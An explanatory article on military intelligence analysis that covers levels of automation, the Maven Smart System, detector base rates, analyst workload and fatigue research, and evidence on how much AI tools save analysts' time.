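# Analyst Workload and Safe Levels of Automation in Military Intelligence

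## What military intelligence analysts do and which parts machines now share

Military intelligence means finding out what an adversary has, where it is and what it intends, and telling a commander in time to act. Analysts do most of the interpreting. Imagery analysts study pictures and video from satellites and drones. Signals analysts study intercepted radio, telephone and data traffic. All-source analysts combine imagery and signals intelligence with agents' reports, captured documents and the press.

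Sensors now produce far more material than analysts can look at, so armed forces have turned to software for part of the work. Some tools are modest, such as a search engine for old reports. Others detect vehicles in satellite images, translate intercepts, draft briefings or rank targets. Handing a task to a tool frees some of the analysts' time, but they also stop looking at some of the material, and looking at it was their most direct way of noticing mistakes. Someone in the unit has to weigh the time saved against that loss when deciding how much to hand over.

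### One question through the intelligence cycle

Armed forces describe intelligence work as a cycle of five stages: direction, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. A hypothetical imagery unit of twelve analysts supports a division and receives about 1,000 images a day. The division's commander asks whether an enemy missile battery has left its garrison and, if so, where it is now.

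In the first stage, direction, the intelligence staff break the question into things a sensor could observe, such as empty vehicle sheds, fresh tracks, launchers on a road, or a change in the battery's radio traffic. They also set a deadline, since an answer that arrives after the battery has fired is of little use. Software can search earlier reports for what the headquarters already knows, and a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) can draft a first list of signs to look for, but people still choose what matters to the commander.

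In collection, a manager assigns satellites, drones and antennas, which are always in short supply. A tool can match requests to available sensors, or use one sensor to cue another, for example by pointing a drone's camera at a spot where a radar has picked up movement.

Processing makes the collected material usable. Software lines the images up with the map, and linguists transcribe and translate the intercepts. This stage includes exploitation, which means turning raw imagery, video or signals into statements about what is there. For example, an analyst looks at a picture and writes that it shows four launchers, two of them under nets, at particular coordinates. The volume of material is greatest at this stage, and so is the appeal of automation. Object detectors mark shapes that resemble launchers, and speech and translation software produces a rough English text. *Defence AI Beyond the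 Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes software that could quickly sift and condense intercepts in several languages, but warns that scattered, sparse data in classified settings still hamper such tools.

During analysis, an analyst weighs the four launchers against other evidence, checking whether they could be decoys, whether the radio traffic fits, and whether the same vehicles sat under the same nets last month. The analyst then makes a judgement and states how confident it is, for example that the battery probably left on Tuesday night and is probably in the forest to the east. Tools can retrieve related reports, summarise them, and rank possible hiding places. An October 2026 BBC report, which also appeared on MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites sources who said that analysts organise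 satellite and drone imagery in one platform and then feed the data into language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets.

Dissemination puts the answer in front of the commander, usually in very few words. Drafting is an easy task to hand over. One of the BBC's sources, who had seen a demonstration, said that officials frequently used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. The commander reads the page, asks something new, and the cycle starts again. (Real units run several stages at once and skip back and forth; the cycle is a teaching device as much as a procedure.)

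Each stage passes on less information than it received. An hour of video becomes a line of text, and that line becomes half a sentence in a brief. If an analyst or a machine mislabels a fuel truck as a launcher during processing, the label reaches the commander without the blurred picture behind it. But an analyst who examined the picture knows it was blurred and can say so when the commander asks.

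### Automation, autonomy and two scales for measuring them

The level of automation is how much of a task the tool does without a person, from offering information to acting on its own conclusion. Autonomy is the high end of that scale, where the tool's conclusion takes effect without a person approving it first. A decision support system is software that gathers, sorts or interprets information and suggests conclusions to a person, who decides.

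Autonomy in this sense has little to do with how capable the software is. A tripwire that sets off a camera is autonomous, but a very capable language model that drafts a paragraph for an analyst to rewrite is not.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). They were writing about remotely operated submersibles, whose operators could not steer every movement over a slow link. The table paraphrases a later version of the scale, now the standard one, and applies it to the illustration unit's decision about where to send a drone next to look for the missing launchers.

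| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the analyst picks the search area alone |
| 2 | Lists every area that the drone could search |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one area |
| 5 | Recommends one area and sends the drone if the analyst approves |
| 6 | Selects an area and sends the drone unless the analyst vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Sends the drone, then always informs the analyst |
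| 8 | Sends the drone and informs the analyst only on request |
| 9 | Sends the drone and informs the analyst only if its own rules call for that |
| 10 | Sends the drone and takes no account of the analyst |

Autonomy, as defined above, begins at level 6. A person can stop the drone at either level 5 or level 6. At level 5 the drone waits for the analyst's approval, but at level 6 it goes ahead unless the analyst intervenes, even if the analyst is busy or asleep.

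The ten levels describe a choice between actions, but most of what intelligence tools do comes before any such choice. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A tool can be highly automated at one stage and play no part in the next. The stages divide a single task, while the intelligence cycle divides the work of a whole organisation, so each step of the cycle can contain all four stages. Both schemes use the word "analysis", but in the four-stage model it covers any inference from data, including the reading of a single image.

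For acquiring information, Parasuraman and his co-authors ranked filtering as a higher level of automation than highlighting, because filtering removes the raw data from sight. The difference matters a great deal in imagery work. A highlighting tool puts a box around a suspicious shape and leaves the rest of the picture in view, while a filtering tool shows the analyst only the pictures with suspicious shapes in them.

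### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main AI-enabled platform for fusing intelligence and planning operations is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work launched by memorandum in April 2017. Drones were sending back more full-motion video than analysts could watch, and the project's stated aim was only to reduce their workload by having software review some of it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the first version as computer vision that sorted drone footage of Middle Eastern battlegrounds and picked out possible militant hideouts. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor drove the project from the start, according to *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (Il Foglio, 2026); Google, an early contractor, withdrew in 2018 after its employees revolted, and the data-analysis company Palantir took its place.

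The present system does far more than sort video. It draws on radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications, maps and written intelligence reports, and shows the result as one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, as Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reported. (In November the department renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America.) Maven is better understood as a place where many tools run than as one tool. RUSI lists among its AI-enabled functions:

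- fusing data and intelligence
- spotting, classifying and tracking objects and people
- creating, testing and prioritising courses of action
- cueing sensors and matching weapons to targets
- estimating collateral damage
- assessing the results of a strike

The level of automation differs from one function to the next, as RUSI points out, so a single level for "Maven" would mean nothing.

Use of Maven has grown quickly. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that a May 2024 contract would bring the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run US operations. A senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. At least roughly half of September's users had therefore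 been on the system for less than nine months. The official linked the increase to the war with Iran, which began between those dates. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, with a standing place in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year.

Maven's users include the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and parts of the intelligence community, according to ExecutiveGov, which also reports growth into logistics, force readiness and budgeting. Many of the 100,000 users are therefore not intelligence analysts. The Marine Corps widened access again with a licence that took effect on 1 October 2026. Terrill reported for Military Times that it opens Maven to every command in the service, including the reserves, on any network that a Marine has permission to use. The earlier licence covered only certain units on the military's network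 for secret material. About 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before an August training summit.

Terrill also relays the officials' figure that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and operational work. It is unclear from this figure how many of those pages a person opens. At two minutes a page, reading them all would take 25,000 people a full eight-hour day, so for most of that text, people can only check a sample.

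NATO acquired Maven in March 2025. Ukraine's forces also use it, among other things to help intercept Russian attack drones, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence*. UNN's *Poland has signed an agreement with Palantir on using AI for defense*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Poland signed a five-year agreement with Palantir worth about $300 million on 27 November 2026, and that Poland alone is to hold the keys, servers and data.

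It is harder to establish which language models run inside Maven, because they changed during 2026 and the accounts conflict. Maven began using Anthropic's Claude in late 2024. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But former officials and contractors, most of them speaking anonymously, told the BBC that Claude was part of Maven and still in wide use in the last days of September. On 5 October the department said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

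Six days later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the replacement was complete. He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, plus open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The people who build an application choose the model for it. Sankar has a commercial interest in presenting models as interchangeable, and he said that the freedom to switch drives Palantir's growth. Still, his account fits the department's statement and is the best available description of Maven in late 2026. A unit that relies on such an application may see the same screen after the model has changed, and what its analysts learned about the old model's mistakes may no longer apply.

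### Three tools on the scales

The 2017 video detector mainly automates the first of the four stages, acquiring information, and a little of the second, since it also labels what it finds. Its level of automation is moderate if it only draws boxes on footage that an analyst still watches, and high if it selects which footage the analyst sees. In both cases it doesn't help with deciding or acting, so it is at level 1 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale for those two stages.

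A summarising tool at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, works mainly at the second stage. It collects incoming State Department cables, selects those likely to affect the command's access, bases and overflight rights, and summarises them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. This description comes from one official, who spoke to DefenseScoop. If it is accurate, the tool is highly automated at two stages, because it selects the cables and interprets them. An officer who reads only the summary cannot tell what it left out. Although the tool doesn't propose actions, a wrong summary could lead the command to send an aircraft towards closed airspace.

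Maven's targeting functions cover the third stage and part of the fourth. According to Klare, commanders can use the system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. It also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and proposes a course of action, including the munitions. The ranked lists and proposals correspond to levels 3 and 4. If the commander then approves a strike package with a click and the system passes it on, the automation is at level 5. This classification assumes that the official account of human approval is accurate, but RUSI considers the actual degree of oversight in the Iran campaign unclear. If a commander approves every proposal without reading it, the system is formally at level 5 but operates much as it would at level 6.

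### Hits, misses, false alarms and the base rate

Whether a detector is worth using depends on its errors. In standard terms, a hit is an alert when a launcher is present, a false alarm is an alert when none is present, and a miss is a launcher that triggers no alert. The base rate is the share of all items that contain what the unit is looking for.

Suppose 20 of the illustration unit's 1,000 daily images show a launcher, a base rate of 2 per cent. The unit's detector flags 90 per cent of the images with a launcher and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those without one.

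| | Launcher | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 hits | 49 false alarms | 67 |
| No alert | 2 misses | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the detector's 67 alerts, or 27 per cent, are genuine, even though it is right about 90 per cent of the launchers and 95 per cent of the empty images. The base rate of launchers is so low that the 5 per cent of empty images wrongly flagged outnumber the launchers. On a quiet day with 2 launchers in 1,000 images, the same detector would produce about 50 false alarms and at most 2 hits. The unit can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more launchers.

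Analysts can look at each false alarm and reject it, but they have no reason to open the 933 images without alerts, which include the two missed launchers. If they check only the alerts, they look at 67 images instead of 1,000, a reduction of 93 per cent, and will not find those two launchers. To find them, they would have to open the other 933 images, which would eliminate the whole reduction. If the unit added a second tool that turned the 67 alerts directly into a paragraph for the commander, the analysts would no longer spend time on the alerts either, but nobody in the unit would see that 49 of them were false.

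## Measuring analysts' workload and fatigue

A tool helps tired analysts only if it takes over the work that tires them. A unit that buys an object detector may find that its analysts are tired because of rotating night shifts, which the detector does not change. Before automating anything, a unit therefore needs to measure how much strain its analysts are under and identify what kind it is.

Analysts who complain about their workload may be overloaded, bored or exhausted, and each problem has different remedies. Overload means that more work arrives than they can do properly in the time, and the remedies are more people, less work, or a tool that does part of it. Boredom comes from watching for hours while almost nothing happens, and shorter spells at the screen should help. Exhaustion builds up over weeks of night work, poor sleep or violent footage, and calls for better rosters, rest and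 sometimes medical care. Research on stress in the US military also separates boredom from workload. According to *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel*, an early list of stressors included boredom (repetitive work), and later research added workload (long hours and frequent deployments).

### Utilisation

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person relative to the time and attention available. Utilisation is the hours of work that arrive divided by the analyst-hours available, and it measures the time part of workload.

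Suppose the illustration unit, with its twelve analysts and 1,000 images a day, now looks for any military vehicle or weapon instead of only missile launchers. It cuts each image into six screen-sized tiles, and each analyst works ten hours.

| Illustration unit | Per shift |
|---|---|
| Image tiles arriving | 6,000 |
| Tiles that hold an object of interest | 120 (2 per cent) |
| Time to examine a tile | 1 minute |
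| Work arriving | 100 hours |
| Analyst-hours available | 120 |
| Utilisation | 83 per cent |
| Objects found, at a hit rate of 85 per cent | 102 |
| Objects missed | 18 |

If a manager counts only tiles, the unit has 20 hours to spare and utilisation is 83 per cent. But if meals and briefings take an hour from each analyst, only 108 hours remain and utilisation rises to 93 per cent. If the analysts also spend five minutes writing up each of the 102 objects they find, that adds 8.5 hours, and the unit has slightly more work than time.

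Averages are also a poor guide to busy days. A day with 20 per cent more images than usual would fill every available hour in the table, and delays become serious well before that point. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, one analyst handles requests that arrive at random and take varying lengths of time. The average wait is then u/(1 − u) times the average job length, where u is utilisation. If jobs average one hour, the average wait is about five hours at 83 per cent utilisation and 19 hours at 95 per cent. Waits would be much shorter with twelve analysts sharing a queue, but they would also climb steeply as utilisation approached 100 per cent.

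The time per tile is uncertain. Analysts hurry when a backlog grows, so a log that shows one minute per tile may reflect that pressure rather than the time the job needs. Utilisation also doesn't measure how well analysts search, so a unit can keep up with its tiles while missing 18 objects a shift.

### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

The usual way to ask people about workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from perfect at 0 to failure at 100, so a high number is bad on every scale.

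Suppose an analyst in the illustration unit gives ratings of 80, 10, 75, 40, 70 and 55, in that order. The average is 55. Physical demand pulls it down, although it hardly matters in a desk job. To correct for this, the original method has the analyst compare the scales in 15 pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times the analyst chose it. If this analyst chose mental demand five times, time pressure four, effort three, frustration two, performance once and physical demand never, the weighted score would be 71. Many researchers skip the weighting to save time, so two published scores may not be comparable.

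Analysts under different kinds of strain can also have the same average. A colleague who has watched an empty road on video all night might give ratings of 55, 5, 20, 70, 90 and 90, which also average 55. The image analyst is short of time, while the video analyst has plenty of time but is struggling to stay attentive. A manager should read the six ratings separately before deciding what to change.

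People fill in the NASA-TLX from memory, and they judge a shift against the shifts they are used to, so a unit that has been overloaded for a year may rate an overloaded day as normal. No score marks the point at which work becomes unsafe. The questionnaire works best for comparing the same people on the same task, for example before and after a change of roster.

### How detection falls during a watch

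Error rates show whether strain is affecting analysts' output. The best-known pattern is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist in Britain, studied it because wartime radar operators were missing signals. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move in steps around a blank clock face and reported the occasional step that was twice the usual length. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) dates the first major laboratory studies of the problem to his 1948 report.

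The fall in detection typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, and half of it within the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. It comes sooner in difficult tasks, and it is larger when signals are short, when several things appear at once or when events follow each other quickly. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites an experiment in which detection fell by 15 per cent over 30 minutes of monotonous work.

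If an analyst in the illustration unit started with a hit rate of 90 per cent, a fall of that size would reduce it to about 76 per cent. The whole unit would miss 12 of its 120 objects at the fresh rate and about 28 at the tired rate. The unit's average of 18 falls between the two. These numbers may be too pessimistic for still images, because a tile stays on the screen until the analyst moves on, whereas the signal in a typical laboratory task disappears almost at once. Live drone video is much closer to the laboratory task, since an analyst who is looking elsewhere will miss a man who crosses a yard in four seconds.

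People find watching for rare events hard work. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued this in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), partly from the high NASA-TLX ratings that people give to such tasks. They think a watcher has to concentrate without a pause and uses up attention faster than it recovers. Other psychologists attribute the drop in detection to monotony and mind-wandering. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) still treat the cause as an open question after more than 75 years of study. Either theory supports short spells at the screen, but a unit can't assume that a break will restore detection completely.

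### Tired or more cautious

An analyst's hit rate can fall because the analyst has become worse at telling a vehicle from a shadow (a loss of sensitivity), or because the analyst sees as well as before but wants more evidence before reporting anything (a change of criterion). Researchers have used signal detection theory to separate these causes since the early 1960s, as Klein and Feltmate recount. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve.

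The figures below are invented for an analyst in the illustration unit.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 90% | 5% | 2.9 |
| Last hour, if the analyst has become more cautious | 80% | 1.9% | 2.9 |
| Last hour, if the analyst has become less sensitive | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |

The hit rate is the same in both versions of the last hour, but the remedies differ. A cautious analyst may need to hear that the commander would rather have a few more false alarms than a missed launcher, while a less sensitive analyst probably needs a rest.

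*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, notes that many studies rely too heavily on hit rates, and reports an argument that much of the decrement is a change of criterion driven by motivation and effort. That argument is hard to test because, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate*, the usual laboratory tasks produce too few false alarms to calculate sensitivity or criterion reliably. They also object to attributing every miss to "attention", a word that probably covers several kinds of behaviour.

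A more basic difficulty is that an intelligence unit doesn't know what it has missed. In the illustration unit, a second analyst who rechecked 500 of the tiles that the first marked as empty would find only one or two missed objects, because the 18 misses lie among some 5,900 such tiles. A faster way for supervisors to measure how often analysts miss objects is to mix in old tiles whose contents are already known.

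Supervisors need results from several shifts to detect a decline in the hourly hit rate. The 120 real objects come to 12 an hour across the unit, or one an hour for each analyst. With 12 objects, chance alone moves an hourly hit rate by about 10 percentage points either way, nearly as much as the decline the supervisors are looking for. Combining ten shifts reduces this margin to about 3 points. Reaching the same precision for a single analyst would take 120 shifts, which is another reason to use known tiles.

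### Physiological signs

Sensors on the body can measure workload and fatigue during a task, when a questionnaire would interrupt the work and errors are too rare to be a useful measure. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* describes models meant to detect the vigilance decrement from electrical activity at the scalp, including in people and tasks they were not trained on. Units whose staff and missions keep changing need models that generalise in this way. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* tested physiological measures outside the laboratory on professional air traffic controllers.

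Physiological signals are ambiguous on their own. A fast pulse can come from time pressure, coffee or what is on the screen. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, therefore combines physiological data with data on what the operator is doing, and uses a simulated surveillance task as a test case. A unit would also have to persuade its analysts to wear the sensors. It would need to decide who may see the readings, because analysts who fear for their careers will find ways to look alert. For most units, physiological monitoring is better suited to a short trial of a new roster or workstation than to everyday use.

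### Surveys of US Air Force analysts

None of the measures so far covers exhaustion that builds up over months. The best evidence on this kind of exhaustion comes from the US Air Force's Distributed Common Ground System (DCGS), a worldwide network of sites whose staff interpret material from drones and other sensors. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025) describes the network as the service's main system for analysing and exploiting surveillance data. Analysts staff it around the clock from bases far from the fighting and go home to their families after work.

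For *Main Sources of Occupational Stress and Symptoms of Burnout, Clinical Distress* (2012), Prince, Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 411 of these exploitation staff in 2011. They compared them with 152 technicians who kept the DCGS systems running and 200 airmen in support and logistics jobs at the same sites.

| Share above the threshold | Exploitation staff | DCGS technicians | Other airmen |
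|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional exhaustion | 27% | 11% | 8% |
| Clinical distress | 16% | 8% | 3% |
| Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The report's summary table gives slightly different figures, including 24 per cent for exhaustion among exploitation staff and 7 per cent for distress among the other airmen. The exploitation staff were also more cynical about their work but felt as effective in it as the other groups did, so a commander who asked only whether they believed in the mission would have missed the problem.

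The exploitation staff most often named long hours and too few people as their main sources of stress. They also named leadership problems, such as extra duties and inadequate training, and the strain of fighting a war by day and then returning to domestic life. The technicians also complained about hours and staffing, so interpreting imagery doesn't account for all of the stress.

In the survey, exploitation staff on evening or night shifts had about twice the odds of high emotional exhaustion that day workers had. The odds were also twice as high among staff who worked 50 hours or more a week, and more than five times as high among those who slept four hours or less before work. These are associations in a single survey, and exhaustion can cause poor sleep as well as result from it. Only about 30 per cent of the staff replied, and the most exhausted may have been either keener to answer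 or less able to find the time.

### What shorter shifts changed

A larger survey followed in 2016, shortly after the DCGS cut its shifts from 12 hours to between 8 and 10. *Reassessment of Self-Reported Behavioral Health Habits and Other Issues* (Prince, Goodman and colleagues, 2017) reports answers from 1,717 active-duty intelligence staff, a response rate of about 24 per cent across the DCGS community. Of these, 19 per cent worked more than 50 hours a week, down from 30 per cent in the previous survey, which the same research programme reported in 2014. Several respondents wrote that the shorter shifts had improved their sleep, and people who still felt unrested often asked for shifts of that length.

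The amount of sleep, however, had hardly changed. About 63 per cent of the active-duty intelligence staff slept six hours or less before work, and 48 per cent did not feel adequately rested. Among the intelligence staff, 37 per cent of shift workers had trouble driving to or from work because of tiredness, compared with 20 per cent of those on standard days. Among support staff on shifts, the figure was 9 per cent. Prince and colleagues concluded that the intelligence job itself seems to add to the fatigue of shift work, although the support group contained only about 90 people.

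When asked about burnout, 29 per cent of the same 1,717 people reported high emotional exhaustion and 19 per cent reported psychological distress, no better than in 2011. The new shifts had begun too recently for these results to show whether they worked. The results do suggest that a unit should not expect a shorter working day to undo months of fatigue at once. After the 2011 survey, the researchers had also recommended steadier shift rotations, training during duty hours, and filling vacancies before taking on more missions.

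These figures are ten years old and predate Project Maven, so they describe analysts who worked largely without AI tools. More recent research covers related jobs. *Pandemic concerns, occupational stressors, burnout, and psychological distress among U.S. Air Force* (2025) examined the service's drone operators. In its statistical model, worries about the pandemic contributed to stress at work, which contributed to burnout and then distress. The researchers identified five factors as targets for help, including workload and exhaustion.

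### Watching violence

DCGS analysts may have to watch a strike and then study the bodies to confirm its result. In the 2011 survey, 13 per cent of the exploitation staff who answered questions about such scenes had high exposure to combat on screen, and another 39 per cent had moderate exposure. The odds of high emotional exhaustion were almost four times as great in the high-exposure group as in the low-exposure group. But few exploitation staff had symptoms suggesting PTSD, and the staff as a group did not list combat among their main sources of stress.

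*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a 2026 review, reports that rotating shifts, working more than 50 hours a week and spending more than two years in the job were more strongly linked to distress than combat exposure was. In the 2011 data, the estimate for high combat exposure is larger than the one for long hours, but it rests on only 32 heavily exposed people and has a wide margin of error. Those data therefore don't settle which is more strongly linked to distress, and a unit has good reason to address both.

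Interviews with civilian analysts gave similar results. In *Impact of Traumatic Material on Professionals in Analytical and Secondary Investigative Roles*, a study of people who handle distressing evidence in criminal justice, about half of the participants said the evidence disturbed their sleep. Some described images that came back to them at night.

Supervisors cannot measure the strain of watching violent footage from hours alone. They also have to record who watched which strikes, and spread the worst material across the team. Prince and colleagues recommended that commanders and mental health staff jointly talk to analysts after combat missions, and that each unit have a mental health provider with the security clearance to hear what happened. If a tool removed only the empty footage, violent scenes could take up a larger share of each analyst's shift.

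## Estimating how much work automation saves

A unit that has measured its workload can estimate how many hours a tool would save by subtracting the hours people spend checking and maintaining the tool from the hours of work it takes over. The hours of work taken over are easy to find and usually large, but the hours of checking and maintenance are harder to predict because they depend on how often the tool is wrong and how long a person needs to notice.

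### The illustration unit's detector

The illustration unit receives 6,000 image tiles a shift, and 120 of them contain a vehicle or weapon. Suppose its detector now flags all vehicles and weapons, with the same 90 per cent hit rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate it had for launchers, and the analysts open only the flagged tiles. The detector flags 108 of the 120 tiles with an object and 294 of the 5,880 empty ones, a total of 402 alerts.

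An alert takes longer to judge than an average tile because everything the detector flags at least resembles a vehicle, while most empty tiles are obviously empty. The table therefore uses three minutes for each alert instead of one. Its figures are also based on the assumption that the analysts confirm 95 per cent of the true alerts and wrongly reject the rest.

| | Analysts view every tile | Analysts view alerts only |
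|---|---|---|
| Tiles opened | 6,000 | 402 |
| Viewing time | 100 hours | 20 hours |
| Objects found | 102 | 103 |
| Objects missed | 18 | 17 |

The unit finds as much as before in a fifth of the viewing time. Its total hours fall by only two-thirds, from about 120 to 41, because the analysts still spend about 8.5 hours writing up what they find and 12 hours on meals and briefings. No tool can save more than the share of the day that its task took up. If an analyst spends 40 per cent of a shift searching for documents, a search tool that works four times as fast saves 30 per cent of the shift, and one that worked instantly would save 40 per cent.

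The saving depends heavily on the assumed review time per alert and false-alarm rate. If analysts need ten minutes per alert instead of three because they have to pull up older images, the review takes 67 hours. At 15 minutes per alert, the saving disappears. The false-alarm rate may also rise when the unit moves to unfamiliar terrain. At 15 per cent, the detector would raise 990 alerts, which analysts would need about 50 hours to review.

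Checking the tiles without alerts also takes time. If the analysts opened a random tenth of them (560 tiles), they would spend more than nine hours and find about one of the 12 objects that the detector missed.

Those 12 objects make up most of the 17 misses, and they probably differ from the 18 that the analysts used to miss. A person's misses depend partly on tiredness and luck, so they fall on all kinds of objects. A detector tends to miss the same kinds every day, such as vehicles under nets or vehicle models that were not in its training images. A commander looking for a hidden missile battery could therefore be worse off with the detector, even though there is one fewer miss in total.

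### The experiment at the Bundeswehr University

The detector's figures are invented, and controlled measurements of what AI does for intelligence analysts are rare. The best available one comes from an experiment involving text, which Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues ran with soldiers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, a German military university, and reported in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (2025). In a 2024 version of the paper with the same title, they wrote that they knew of no previous empirical study of the question.

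They recruited 30 active-duty soldiers, mainly students on a master's course in intelligence, and excluded one for technical reasons. At random, 14 received a program called deepCOM with its AI functions switched on, and 15 received the same program with those functions switched off. The AI functions were:

- a search that answers whole questions and cites the passages it used
- automatic summaries of each text
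- name tagging, which marks the people, places, organisations and times in a text

The control group had a keyword search instead, and saw the opening words of each paragraph in place of a summary. It had no substitute for the name tagging.

Both groups used the same 50 news texts to study the poison gas attack of 4 April 2017 on Khan Shaykhun, a Syrian town under rebel control. The sarin killed at least 86 people. According to American, British, French and German accounts, the Syrian air force dropped the gas, while Syrian, Russian and Iranian accounts held that a conventional bomb had hit a rebel sarin store. Every text contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful. Another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest had nothing to do with it.

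The soldiers had 30 minutes. For the first 25, they answered an imaginary commander's questions, giving a few key points and the required source for each answer. In the last five, they rated the probability of certain statements on NATO's five-step scale and their confidence in each rating. The answers of seven experienced military analysts served as the standard for comparison. These analysts had done the same exercise with the control group's tools and no time limit, taking 3 hours 49 minutes on average.

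| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the commander's questions | 18.2 | 11.5 |
| Average distance from the experts' probability ratings | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Average distance from the experts' confidence ratings | 1.09 | 1.04 |

Soldiers in the AI group scored 59 per cent more points, a statistically significant difference. Their probability estimates were also closer to the experts', though this difference was only just significant. The two groups did not differ significantly in confidence. Nitzl and colleagues suspect that time pressure made both groups feel they had left something unread. The experts, who could read everything, were more confident than either group.

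Most of the gain came from questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the area or how many people the gas had injured. On questions that required a longer argument or had less clear evidence, the AI group's lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI search got two trick questions wrong because it always found some passage that looked like an answer. One question asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The correct answers were "none" and "nothing". An analyst has to read the sources to catch this kind of mistake, and that reading takes up some of the time the search saved.

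The experiment measured what people achieved in a fixed time, so it did not directly measure hours saved. Roughly estimated, the control group would have needed about 40 minutes, at the pace it was working, to reach the score that the AI group reached in 25, which would be a saving of a little over a third. This assumes that the remaining questions were no harder than the ones the control group had already answered. Nitzl and colleagues also compared the experts' 3 hours 49 minutes with the AI group's 30 minutes as a sign that AI can save time. That comparison is weak because the control group, which had no AI, also finished in 30 minutes.

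Even the main result is imprecise because so few people took part. Based on the published averages and spreads, the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. All the soldiers worked on one scenario, and experienced analysts might gain more or less than students. The design also cannot separate the effects of the three functions. Afterwards, the AI group rated the summaries highest and the name tagging lowest, and some had stopped using the tags after seeing people labelled as places.

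The program was a demonstrator built by the German company Aleph Alpha, which employed one of the paper's four authors. But a keyword search can handle 50 texts, and an AI search might help more with thousands. The experiment is good evidence that such tools help people find facts under time pressure, but much weaker evidence that they help people judge contradictory accounts, which takes up a good part of an all-source analyst's job.

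### Twenty people and two thousand

Maven is reputed to save far more. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, wrote that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System had matched the targeting cell of more than 2,000 people used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Taken at face value, that is a hundredfold saving in staff.

Emelia Probasco is a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The 20 people belonged to the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In these exercises, soldiers find possible targets, filter out the unlawful ones, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. The exercises begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets.

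Probasco and her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. Many of the interviewees had helped build the system and had reason to be proud of it. She was studying how the army and its contractors had developed Maven, and she left out operational details because the system was in use. Perhaps for that reason, she gives no source for the comparison and doesn't define the "performance" that the 20 people matched, which could mean targets per day, minutes from detection to firing, or something else.

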